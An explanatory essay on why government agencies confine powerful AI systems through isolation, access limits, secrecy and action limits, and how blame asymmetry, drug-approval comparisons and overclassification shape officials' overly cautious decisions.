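# Why government agencies confine powerful AI systems, and what confinement costs in usefulness

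## What it means for a government to confine an AI system

A government confines an AI system when it limits where the system runs, who may use it, who may know about it, or what it may do. Governments mostly confine frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because the same model can help a programmer repair a hospital's software and help a criminal break into it. Some measures are routine, such as running an agency's chatbot on a network with no internet connection. A drastic one came in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders of confinement worry about theft, misuse and accidents. Critics reply that it keeps useful tools from people who need them and leaves outsiders unable to check what governments do with them.

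Confinement covers several measures that rest on different laws. Network isolation, also called air-gapping, means running a system on computers with no connection to outside networks. An access restriction limits which people, firms or countries may use a system. Secrecy limits who may know that the system exists or what it can do. Its legal form in the United States is classification, the marking of information as secret. Limits on action let people use the system but rule out some of what it could do. These measures do different things, and a government can easily use one without the others. People tend to treat them as one, probably because a classified government network isolates a model, admits only cleared users and keeps their work secret all at once.

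### One model, four kinds of limit

Suppose a company trains a model that reads a program's source code, finds flaws nobody has reported, and writes exploits, which are short programs that use a flaw to break in. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described AI models with these abilities in its summary of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity. Both a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang would want such a model.

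An agency might first restrict where the model runs, by installing it on servers in a guarded building with no outside network connection. The model can still be publicly known, open to every employee, and free of rules about what it may attempt inside the building. A thief abroad cannot copy the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model) over a network, and an exploit launched by mistake can reach only the machines in the building. Isolation does little, however, to stop an employee from leaving with a good exploit. It also cuts the model off from live systems outside. The model cannot scan the hospital's servers or download yesterday's version of a software library, so staff carry code in and findings out on disks, and the model grows outdated until somebody brings in a newer one.

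An access restriction could instead leave the model on ordinary cloud servers, connected and publicly known, with no limit on what it may attempt, but open accounts for only fifty vetted security teams. The gang could not simply sign up, but the organisations with the weakest defences would probably be excluded too. The White House order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. A list of fifty would leave these users out. An access restriction also requires someone to control who can use the model. If the company publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run it and no official can enforce a list.

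An agency that relies on secrecy instead runs the model on connected machines, for its whole staff and for any purpose, but tells no outsider what the model has found. This keeps rival states from learning which of their systems the agency could enter, and criminals from learning about a security flaw in a widely used program. But the program's maker does not learn about the flaw either, so it stays unfixed, and outside researchers cannot check whether the flaws the model finds are real.

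Secrecy is the hardest form of confinement to separate from the others. People who use a model generally know that it exists, so keeping a model completely secret also restricts access to it. A government can keep a model's capabilities secret without restricting access. Under the White House order, officials measure the cyber skills of AI models by a classified process, and a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A company could sell such a model worldwide while the test remained secret.

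Last, the company offers the model on a public website, with a full description, to anyone who opens an account. The model reports flaws and suggests repairs, but it refuses to write exploits and cannot change a running system. Developers can impose such limits through training, through filters that block certain requests, or by withholding the passwords and network permissions that an action requires. The gang can't get a working exploit from the model unless it finds a jailbreak, a way around the refusals, and the model can't shut down a hospital's computers by installing a bad repair. The limits also make the model less useful to defenders, who use exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which of several hundred warnings to deal with first. And because the model can't install repairs itself, an urgent repair may have to wait until someone is awake to install it.

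The form of confinement matters at least as much as its severity. If an agency fears that its own analysts will trust a faulty answer, disconnecting the system from the network does nothing to reduce that risk, and the agency still loses all the usefulness the connection provided.

### The agency's own AI and the company's product

Governments confine AI in two different settings. In one, an agency wants a model for its own staff. The agency is the customer and usually the operator, so its officials choose the network, the users and the permissions, and a bad choice harms the staff and whoever depends on their work.

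American policy on AI for national security currently favours speed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructed military and intelligence bodies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Pentagon already wanted the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release to be a main criterion in future purchases, and had created a board that can waive obstacles not imposed by statute.

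In the other setting, a company wants to release a model and the government wants to slow, narrow or shape the release. Because the model belongs to someone else, officials need either a law that reaches the company or the company's consent, and much of the burden falls on customers who had no say. The White House order relies on consent. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. Anthropic received the directive, which was mandatory, ten days after President Trump signed the order.

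The same administration was therefore rushing frontier models into its agencies and adding new restrictions on public access in the same month. These policies are compatible, since a state may want a capability for itself and not for others. But an argument about one setting often fails in the other. For example, a ministry can fairly loosen controls because its users are vetted employees, but that reason doesn't apply to a public website.

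### Testing, bans and the exclusion of suppliers

Testing a model before release counts as confinement only if release has to wait for the test or depends on its outcome. Otherwise the test just produces knowledge about the model, and the developer may release it whatever the result. The 30-day window in the White House order is a borderline case, because a participating developer may agree to withhold the model from everyone else for some weeks, which amounts to a short, voluntary access restriction. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that companies feel obliged to meet. For this new arrangement, that is only a prediction, though a reasonable one.

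Confinement leaves an AI system working for some users, whereas a ban removes it from everyone or forbids some use of it altogether. In practice, the difference may depend on whether a company can carry out the narrower order. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the June directive did not call for a general shutdown. But Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, so the access restriction temporarily had the effect of a ban.

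Excluding a supplier differs from confining an AI system because it targets a firm, and may have nothing to do with what the firm's model can do. Under the White House memorandum, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, is another example of exclusion. Private customers can still use an excluded firm's model, and the agency can still buy an equally powerful one from a rival. Losing the tool may feel much like confinement to an analyst, but the remedy is a new contract rather than a safer model or a looser rule.

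### How the machinery works

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A person may see such information only if they have a clearance (a favourable decision on their eligibility), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know that particular information for an official task.

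Officials may classify only information that the government owns, has produced or controls, and they may not classify anything to restrain competition. They therefore cannot classify a company's commercial AI model just because it looks dangerous, but they can classify the results of their own tests on it, even if the model is public.

The main control on AI that agencies use themselves is the authorization to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, defines it in its glossary entry *authorization to operate* as a senior official's decision to authorize a system's operation and explicitly accept the risk. The system may not run until a named person signs.

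Getting that signature is a long process, which *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes step by step. The team that wants the system first has to find an official with authority over it, which can take months because there is no central directory. The team then rates the sensitivity of the data and selects security controls from a catalogue of more than 1,000, of which several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. Engineers put the controls in place and document them, assessors check them, and the official decides whether to sign. Applications built on a platform that the government has already approved can inherit over 80 percent of their controls, which shortens the work considerably.

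The approval covers a system used by certain people for a certain mission. Using the same software for a different mission with different staff currently requires a separate approval, and a military system that handles raw intelligence data may also need one from the intelligence side. An office can therefore be unable to use a model that another office in the same building uses every day.

Estimates of how long approval takes are rough. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put it at up to two years, long enough for a model to be out of date by the time it arrives. But Carroll searched public and internal government records for reliable figures and found none, so two years is better read as an official's account of the bad cases than as an average. The Pentagon's chief information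 officer, Kirsten Davies, has announced an overhaul of the process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

Export controls can restrict a private company's product, which classification cannot do. They are rules on the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries or their citizens, and in the United States the Commerce Department administers most of those that cover commercial technology. American rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This helps explain why the June directive, as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, extended to "foreign national Anthropic employees". Because such controls restrict people by nationality and not by purpose, they exclude a Canadian who defends a hospital network but not an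 American criminal. Complying also requires a company to know its users' citizenship, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls for establishing it.

Several agencies carry out this work, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own sensitive systems. A second presidential memorandum, dated 12 June 2026 according to Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), made the NSA the "National Manager" for the cybersecurity of national security systems, the computers that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The order on AI and cybersecurity also lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. Ropes & Gray call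 this significant because an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, now judges commercial products by criteria that developers may be unable to see in advance. The NSA has rare expertise in software flaws, which it also exploits to gather intelligence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests commercial models and works with their developers. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department a consultative role through NIST's director. The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models. Neither is a licensing authority. RUSI notes that both have moved from "safety" towards "security", the British institute by changing its name and the American centre through a mandate centred on national security. RUSI also contrasts the American arrangement with the European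 Union's, where the AI Office can require access to general-purpose models under powers set out in published law.

### Availability as part of security

Officials usually justify confinement on security grounds. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* describes information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means guarding against improper changes, confidentiality means keeping to the authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

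Congress did not rank these goals. A system that nobody can use may keep its information perfectly secret and still fail the test of availability. Presidents of both parties have taken the same position. The White House memorandum of June 2026 includes availability in its definition of AI security, and the White House order of 2009 requires agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify for it. An official who locks a system away is therefore choosing one part of security over another, not just giving up usefulness.

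Availability in this sense is owed to authorized users, and the definition does not specify who they should be. The argument therefore has force for an agency whose cleared analysts cannot reach a tool they are entitled to use, but very little for a private company's customers, who are not users of a federal system and need other grounds to oppose a release restriction.

Even inside government, the law treats the goals less equally than the definition suggests. The same section of the U.S. Code defines a security "incident" chiefly as an event that endangers integrity, confidentiality or availability "without lawful authority". A leak meets that definition, and agencies have to report it. An official who refuses to approve a system, or delays the request for a year, acts within lawful authority, so there is no incident to report, however much work goes undone.

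## Why officials answer more for harm than for lost benefit

Voters, reporters and politicians tend to punish officials more for visible harm than for benefits that never arrive. One example of this blame asymmetry is that the law requires an agency to report a leak but not a year's delay. If the tendency is strong, even honest and competent officials will confine AI systems more tightly than the public interest requires.

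Harm from an approved AI system is easier to see, and to trace to a decision, than the benefit lost when an official refuses one. Suppose a benefits agency could let its staff use a chatbot to draft replies to claimants. If an official approves the chatbot and it leaks medical records, reporters can interview the victims and investigators can find the approval with her name on it. If she refuses, 200,000 claimants each wait perhaps four days longer for a letter. They don't know that a faster reply was possible, and a claimant who guessed it could hardly prove that the refusal caused the delay. People judge officials mostly on what they can see, so an official who wants to keep her reputation has reason to refuse the chatbot, or to isolate it until it can cause no scandal, even when claimants would gladly accept the risk.

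American procedure adds to this imbalance because an authorization to operate requires a named person to accept the risk of running a system, while nobody has to formally accept the risk of going without it.

### Blame, constraints and negativity bias

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. Politicians who fear blame keep awkward subjects off the agenda, hand difficult decisions to others, look for scapegoats and switch to popular positions. They also give up discretion, even where it would have let them claim credit. A minister who leaves decisions about AI to a security board gives up credit for useful tools in order to be able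 to blame the board for failures.

Weaver wrote about elected politicians, but the civil servant who approves software never faces the voters. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) covers a wider range of people, whom he divided into "blame makers" and "blame takers" (quoted in Hinterleitner and Sager 2016). Hood described officials who choose procedures and policies because they attract little blame, for instance by following a protocol to the letter or by not offering a risky service at all. Blame can also hurt more than an official's chances of promotion. Hinterleitner and Sager describe the losses in terms of whatever goals the officeholder pursues in public service, so an official who cares only about the mission may still fear a scandal because it could end the programme.

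James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) argues that public managers attend to constraints before goals. A company's managers can look at profits, but an agency's goals are often vague or in conflict. The rules that constrain it, such as those on purchasing, hiring, privacy and security, are specific, and outsiders can easily check whether it obeys them. An agency with this habit could turn down a system that fails one of several hundred security controls without asking how useful the system would be, even if none of its officials feared a scandal.

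Negativity bias has some experimental support. In *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction*, Olsen (2015) reported two experiments in which a large, nationally representative sample of Danes evaluated hospital services after seeing a figure for patient satisfaction. Some saw that 90 percent of patients were satisfied, and others saw the equivalent figure, that 10 percent were dissatisfied. In both experiments, the people who saw the dissatisfaction figure thought worse of the service. A change of wording could have this effect without any special sensitivity to bad news, and Olsen claimed only "some support" for the view that negativity bias caused part of the shift. The effect was weaker among people who had worked in a hospital or had seen satisfaction rates before. It may also be weaker among the people who judge an agency's security officials, such as inspectors and legislators' staff, because they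 are often experienced too.

A study of politicians comes closer to the relationship between an official and her superiors. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials data on the performance of public bodies. The data made them more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when performance was poor, and managers got no matching credit for good results. Neither experiment measured whether officials refuse useful things as a result, so the last step of the argument rests on theory and cases.

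### A model of the threshold

A small calculation shows how far blame could move a decision. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. A system brings a benefit of 100 if an agency approves it, and with probability *p* it also causes a harm of 1,000. Refusal brings nothing. Society gains from approval as long as the benefit exceeds the expected harm:

100 > *p* × 1,000, so *p* < 10%

Now suppose that the official who decides receives 1 percent of the credit for the benefit and 30 percent of the blame for the harm, and cares about nothing else. Approval is worth 1 to her, and the harm would cost her 300:

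1 > *p* × 300, so *p* < 0.33%

When the chance of harm is between 0.33 percent and 10 percent, the official refuses systems that the public would want. Her threshold is 30 times stricter than society's because her share of the blame is 30 times her share of the credit. If *B* is the benefit, *H* the harm, *c* the credit share and *b* the blame share, society's threshold is *B*/*H* and the official's is (*c*/*b*) × (*B*/*H*). Dividing society's threshold by hers cancels the stakes and leaves *b*/*c*. In this model, a more useful system raises the risk she will accept, but her threshold remains 30 times stricter than society's. An official who took equal shares of the credit and the blame, however small, would decide exactly as society would wish.

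The same arithmetic can explain why she might isolate a system rather than refuse it. If the chance of harm is 2 percent, approving unrestricted use is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to society but 1 − 6 = −5 to the official, so she will not allow it. If running the system on a sealed network cuts the benefit to 40 and the chance of harm to 0.1 percent, the isolated system is worth 39 to society and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to her, so she approves it. She can then truthfully report that the agency has adopted AI, although the public gets less than half the value it would have gotten from unrestricted use.

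The result depends heavily on the assumption that she cares only about credit and blame. If she instead gives a weight of 10 percent to the public interest and 90 percent to her own position, her threshold rises from 0.33 percent to about 2.9 percent, nearly nine times as high. That is still too strict, but even a small weight on the public interest raises it this much because the benefit to society is so much larger than anything she would gain herself. Real officials vary in how much they care about the public interest, and where several of them must all agree, the most fearful one sets the threshold.

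How much the public blames an official for harm from a company's product depends on her legal role. If a company releases a model without asking anyone and a criminal misuses it, people will mostly blame the company. If an official had to approve the release, they will partly blame her. Even a voluntary test may shift some blame to officials, since a reporter can ask what the testers knew. Making officials responsible for checking models therefore probably makes them more cautious, whatever the tests reveal. Officials who decide whether to classify a document are also blamed more for harm than for lost benefit, which contributes to excessive classification.

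### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have faced this kind of choice for decades, and researchers have better data on it for medicines than for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary that attacks the agency for excessive caution, argues that newspapers write about the people a bad drug killed but overlook those who died for want of a good one, who lie in an "invisible graveyard". Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, concluded that the FDA gives too much weight to errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse.

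Showing that a regulator is too cautious requires an estimate of how cautious it should be. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated one in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* By convention, a drug passes its trial only if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of doing as well by luck. In a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more good ones. Isakov and colleagues estimated the harm to patients' health from each kind of mistake and looked for the threshold that minimizes the expected total harm.

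An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows how this works. Leaving aside what happens during the trial itself, the expected cost is

½ × *N* × (*c*₁ × α + *c*₂ × β)

where *N* is the number of patients, α the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting a good one. The ½ reflects an assumption that the drug is as likely to work as not. The cost per patient of a useless drug, *c*₁, is 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), which the authors took from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The cost per patient of missing a good drug, *c*₂, is the severity of the disease. They estimated it by adding deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. The full model adds the harm to volunteers who take a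 useless drug and the cost to everyone of waiting while a larger trial runs.

For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold at between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, roughly ten times the standard. A patient with a few months to live and no treatment loses little by trying a drug that fails, but loses a great deal if a drug that works never becomes available. For prostate cancer they put the best threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the standard is too lax for that disease. The 2015 version, whose figures differ slightly, covers 25 leading causes of early death. Some of its results follow.

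| Disease | Severity (0 to 1) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Standard of 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | too strict |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | too strict |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | too strict |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | about right |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | too lax |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | too lax |

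The best threshold is looser than the standard for 20 of the 25 diseases, and more than twice as loose for 11 of them. It is stricter for the other five, which all have a severity below 0.07. For these diseases, the estimates imply that missing a good drug harms each patient less than taking a useless one.

This partly supports the blame argument, since most of the errors run in the direction it predicts. But officials who feared only the visible victims of bad drugs would have been too strict everywhere, and in five cases the standard is too permissive. A simpler explanation, that the FDA applies one number to diseases that differ enormously, fits both kinds of error. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the conventional values came into medicine from other industries, especially manufacturing, where a wrong rejection wastes a batch of goods. On this explanation, the FDA is more like Wilson's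 agency, which obeys a fixed constraint, than Weaver's politician, who avoids blame.

Conventional trials look more cautious when one counts the good drugs they miss. Their designers usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, so the trials miss one in five. In the designs that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, that chance is above 98 percent for prostate cancer and all but one of the other diseases. These designs require larger trials, so for prostate cancer the way to reduce lost benefit would be to gather more evidence, not to loosen the standard.

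These estimates depend on assumptions about the drugs being tested. The best thresholds would be stricter if fewer than half of the drugs that reach a trial work, and looser if some useless drugs have no harmful side effects. AI has no counterpart to the disease statistics, and an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it, while a bad drug mostly harms those who take it. The finding about uniform standards probably applies to AI better than any of the numbers do. A single set of security rules for every AI tool would hold back a program that summarises public documents and might still be too weak for one that can write exploits.

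### The chatbot bans of 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several American government bodies barred their staff from using it or its competitors. In September 2023 the Space Force temporarily banned web-based generative AI tools on government computers because of concerns about data security. In March 2024 the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives barred congressional staff from using Microsoft's Copilot, saying it might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The National Archives blocked ChatGPT on its network that May, also to protect its data.

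President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI and asked them instead to limit access to particular services after assessing specific risks. This suggests that the White House knew agencies tended to impose such bans.

The government later relaxed these bans. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that agencies could run in their own cloud environments (Vaintrob, 2025, *The AI Adoption Gap*). In August, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT's business version for a year at a dollar per agency. The House began to adopt Copilot a month later. In December, the Pentagon opened a platform with Google's Gemini to its whole workforce, including the Space Force.

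The episode fits the blame argument. A leaked file would have been easy to trace to the office that allowed the chatbot, while no report counted the hours staff spent writing summaries by hand. But the officials may also have been right. A consumer chatbot sends whatever an employee types to a company's servers, and in 2023 the agencies had few contracts that governed what the company did with it. By 2025 they could buy versions that protected their data better. In the threshold model, the probability of harm had fallen, so an official with balanced incentives might have refused in 2023 and approved in 2025.

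Over the same period, a new administration began demanding rapid adoption, so officials got more credit for approving a chatbot and risked more by refusing one. Because the products and the incentives changed together, the reversal cannot show which mattered more. To separate their effects, one would need to find an agency that kept its ban after a safe version became available or lifted it before then.

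The bans were also narrower than they sound, because the government was blocking public chatbots while approving other AI systems. Vaintrob, who thinks the government adopts AI much too slowly, reports that the number of AI uses disclosed by civilian agencies more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. She attributes the slowness partly to incentives, since staff take a risk when they try something new and get little reward if it works. But she also lists scarce technical talent, tight budgets, old computers, convoluted purchasing rules and burdensome legal requirements, any of which could slow an agency even if its staff had no fear of blame.

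### When officials get blamed for delay

When there is a rival, officials can also be blamed for refusing a system, which the argument so far has assumed never happens. An intelligence chief whose service missed an attack because its analysts lacked a tool will have to explain why, and a general who loses a battle to a better-equipped enemy can't excuse the defeat by citing a clean security record. If the official also bears a share *r* of the blame for benefits lost through refusal, her threshold in the model becomes ((*c* + *r*)/*b*) × (*B*/*H*). With the earlier numbers, a 5 percent share raises it from 0.33 to 2 percent. With a 29 percent share, she decides as society would wish. With a 40 percent share, she approves systems with a 13 percent chance of harm, which society would refuse.

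Federal spending is consistent with this. Vaintrob puts the Department of Defense's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90 percent, although the department has historically accounted for a minority of federal spending on information technology. Unlike the agency that pays pensions, it has foreign rivals, but it also has more uses for some kinds of AI, so rivalry is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

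Even militaries tend to resist new technology until an enemy poses an immediate threat. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that senior Ukrainians at first resisted cheap drones that a pilot steers through a video feed, and later resisted drones on fibre-optic cables, because both looked primitive. They accepted them when the alternative was losing more territory. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects that a total war with an equal adversary would lower most of the American barriers to military AI, though some technical and industrial problems would persist. He expects the barriers to stay high in peacetime and even in a limited war.

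A crisis may also push officials to move too fast. Vaintrob warns that agencies that adopt AI slowly now may rush later, after a conspicuous failure or a change in political priorities, and cut corners on testing. Blame for delay can therefore correct excessive caution without producing good judgment, because officials are still reacting to the latest visible failure.

Leaders can also reward speed deliberately. In the 1990s Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page from a website critical of the agency, claims that these reforms reduced the number of good drugs the FDA wrongly rejected without increasing the number of bad ones it approved. Its evidence is that the rate of drug withdrawals did not rise. This evidence is weak on its own, because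 regulators may not discover a drug's harm for years, and it comes from people who already favoured faster approval. Still, it suggests that money and deadlines can partly offset the asymmetry without a change in how newspapers report deaths.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, but Steckler doubts that an order alone will make commanders accept the failures this requires while promotion still rewards those who avoid them. In 2023, the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Although the deputy secretary of defense personally backed it, the program had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Two officials who worked on it blamed procedures, above all the decision to spend the armed services' existing money through their existing contracts. Fear of blame may have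 shaped those procedures, but Steckler's account does not establish that.

A case from Steckler's own service fits the blame argument less easily. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The combination soon disappointed, and some units left the drones at home when they went to war. The Army kept the project going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler attributes this to a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and to junior leaders having no channel for objections. Fear of blame may lead an official to refuse a new system, but once she or her superiors have approved it, the same fear can keep a bad system running for a decade, because withdrawing it means admitting a mistake.

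## Why agencies classify more than they need to

An official deciding whether to mark a document secret risks more blame for too little caution than for too much, much like one deciding whether to approve a chatbot. Officials therefore usually overclassify, marking information secret when it could safely be public. This matters for AI because officials who classify what they know about a model also limit who can argue with them about it.

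### Penalties for one kind of mistake

In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge reported that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate who let sensitive information out, but rarely criticised one who protected too much, so staff tended to "play safe". The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that officials who shared information likewise risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties, while nobody punished those who withheld it. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) collected these findings in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group.

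President Obama's 2009 order on classification tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and it lets agencies discipline people for improper marking as well as for leaks. But Goitein and Shapiro found that agencies rarely if ever held anyone accountable for needless marking and had no reliable way to find out who was doing it. The small federal office that oversees classification can report violations but can't punish them.

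An official may overclassify because she is busy, even if she fears nothing. She has to check a document for anything sensitive before leaving it unmarked, but she can classify it by picking a level from a drop-down menu. She is supposed to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, but when Goitein and Shapiro wrote, the rules did not require her to write it down. Former officials from the Defense Secretary's office admitted that, under time pressure, they had classified virtually everything they produced before a decision.

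The markings then spread from one document to the next. Only 2,378 officials could make original classification decisions in 2010, but anyone who repeats information they classified in a new document must carry the marking forward. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, Moynihan (1997) reported 21,871 original Top Secret designations and 374,244 derivative ones for 1995, or about 17 for each original. One overcautious judgment about an AI test could spread in the same way to every briefing that mentions the result.

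### Secrets as a source of standing

The German sociologist Max Weber accepted that some work requires secrecy, but argued that bureaucracies extend it much further because knowledge that nobody else has protects them from criticism and strengthens them against a legislature. In a passage from *Economy and Society* (1922), he called the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy". Harper's *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009) gives the passage in English.

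Goitein and Shapiro give several examples of officials who behaved as Weber would expect. A general told one expert on secrecy that he read only papers marked Top Secret, which gives people who want generals to read their work a reason to mark it that way. A former CIA official described moving an operation into a restricted channel to cut off a colleague who had begun to object to it. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some material to keep it from staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, a different office. Fear of leaks doesn't easily explain that case, since the people shut out had clearances and were working on the same problem.

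Some officials classify documents to hide misconduct. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, ordered staff to classify any document about radiation experiments on people that might turn public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The 2009 order forbids classifying information for such reasons. But the ban depends on intent, and an official can nearly always name a security concern as well.

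Insiders disagree about which motive matters most. One former Reagan official thought protecting turf accounted for up to 90 percent of classification. Erwin Griswold, who as Solicitor General had argued for keeping the Pentagon Papers secret, later wrote that classifiers mainly worried about embarrassment. The remedy depends on which motive dominates. An agency can reassure a fearful official by promising not to punish honest mistakes, but that will not stop one who hoards information to gain an advantage over a rival.

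### How much secrecy is needless

Most estimates of overclassification are guesses by experienced people. Rodney McDaniel, who was executive secretary of the National Security Council under Reagan, believed that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. A senior Defense Department official under George W. Bush estimated that 50 percent was unnecessary. In 1970 a Pentagon task force chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz thought the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". Goitein and Shapiro describe no sample or method behind any of these figures.

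Some data on overclassification come from declassification requests, in which any member of the public may ask an agency to review a particular document. Between 1996 and 2010, agencies released all or part of 92 percent of the pages they reviewed and kept the other 8 percent entirely secret. These figures don't show how many pages should never have been secret, because the 92 percent includes any page on which an official released even one line. Requesters also tend to ask for historical documents, whose secrets may have been real once and since expired. In 2010, cleared employees formally challenged 722 classification markings, and agencies changed only 16 percent of them in whole or part, though fear of annoying a superior may have kept other employees from objecting.

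The federal oversight office has also published high error rates, but they are better evidence of carelessness than of overclassification. In 2009 it reviewed documents at 15 agencies, and at three-quarters of those agencies it found discrepancies in more than half of the documents. The errors it looks for include missing labels, such as the line that identifies who made the classification decision, so a properly classified document can fail the review.

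The evidence that agencies classify too much is much stronger than the evidence of how much. Eight official inquiries complained of it between 1956 and 2004, under presidents of both parties and in both war and peace. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI, and the older percentage estimates don't apply to it.

### Why the commissions changed little

The best-known example of the harm comes from the 9/11 Commission. Before the attacks, the CIA knew that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another was already in the country, but it did not tell the FBI. The commission blamed a system in which people had to show a need to know before anyone would share information with them. Analysts can rarely show that they need information they don't know exists. Overclassification was only part of that failure, since an agency can also withhold information that is correctly classified.

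Seven years earlier, Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy had compared secrecy to regulation. Ordinary regulations are public, so people can object to them, but with secrecy, the commission wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". It wanted Congress to define secrecy in a statute. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission Calls Overhaul Secrecy System*, the commission also proposed that classification lapse after 10 years unless an agency renewed it, and after 30 years unless the agency could demonstrate that disclosure would cause harm.

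Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress that most of the recommendations were never carried out, including the first, which was for a statute. Presidents still set most of the rules by executive order.

Goitein and Shapiro proposed changing the incentives of individual officials instead. Officials would write a short explanation whenever they classified a document, inspectors would audit a sample, and employees who successfully challenged a marking would receive a small cash award. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the study, supported a pilot project but doubted that written explanations would reduce classification. An official who sincerely believes that a document is sensitive can easily say so in a sentence. The audits and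 awards look more promising because they give someone other than the classifier a reason to look for mistakes.

### How secrecy about AI can reinforce itself

In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht argues that once important information about AI is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the knowledge, secure facilities and capacity to make decisions about it. Outsiders can't contest the claim without seeing the evidence. The agencies are then likely to get the next task too, which produces more classified evidence and leaves outsiders further behind.

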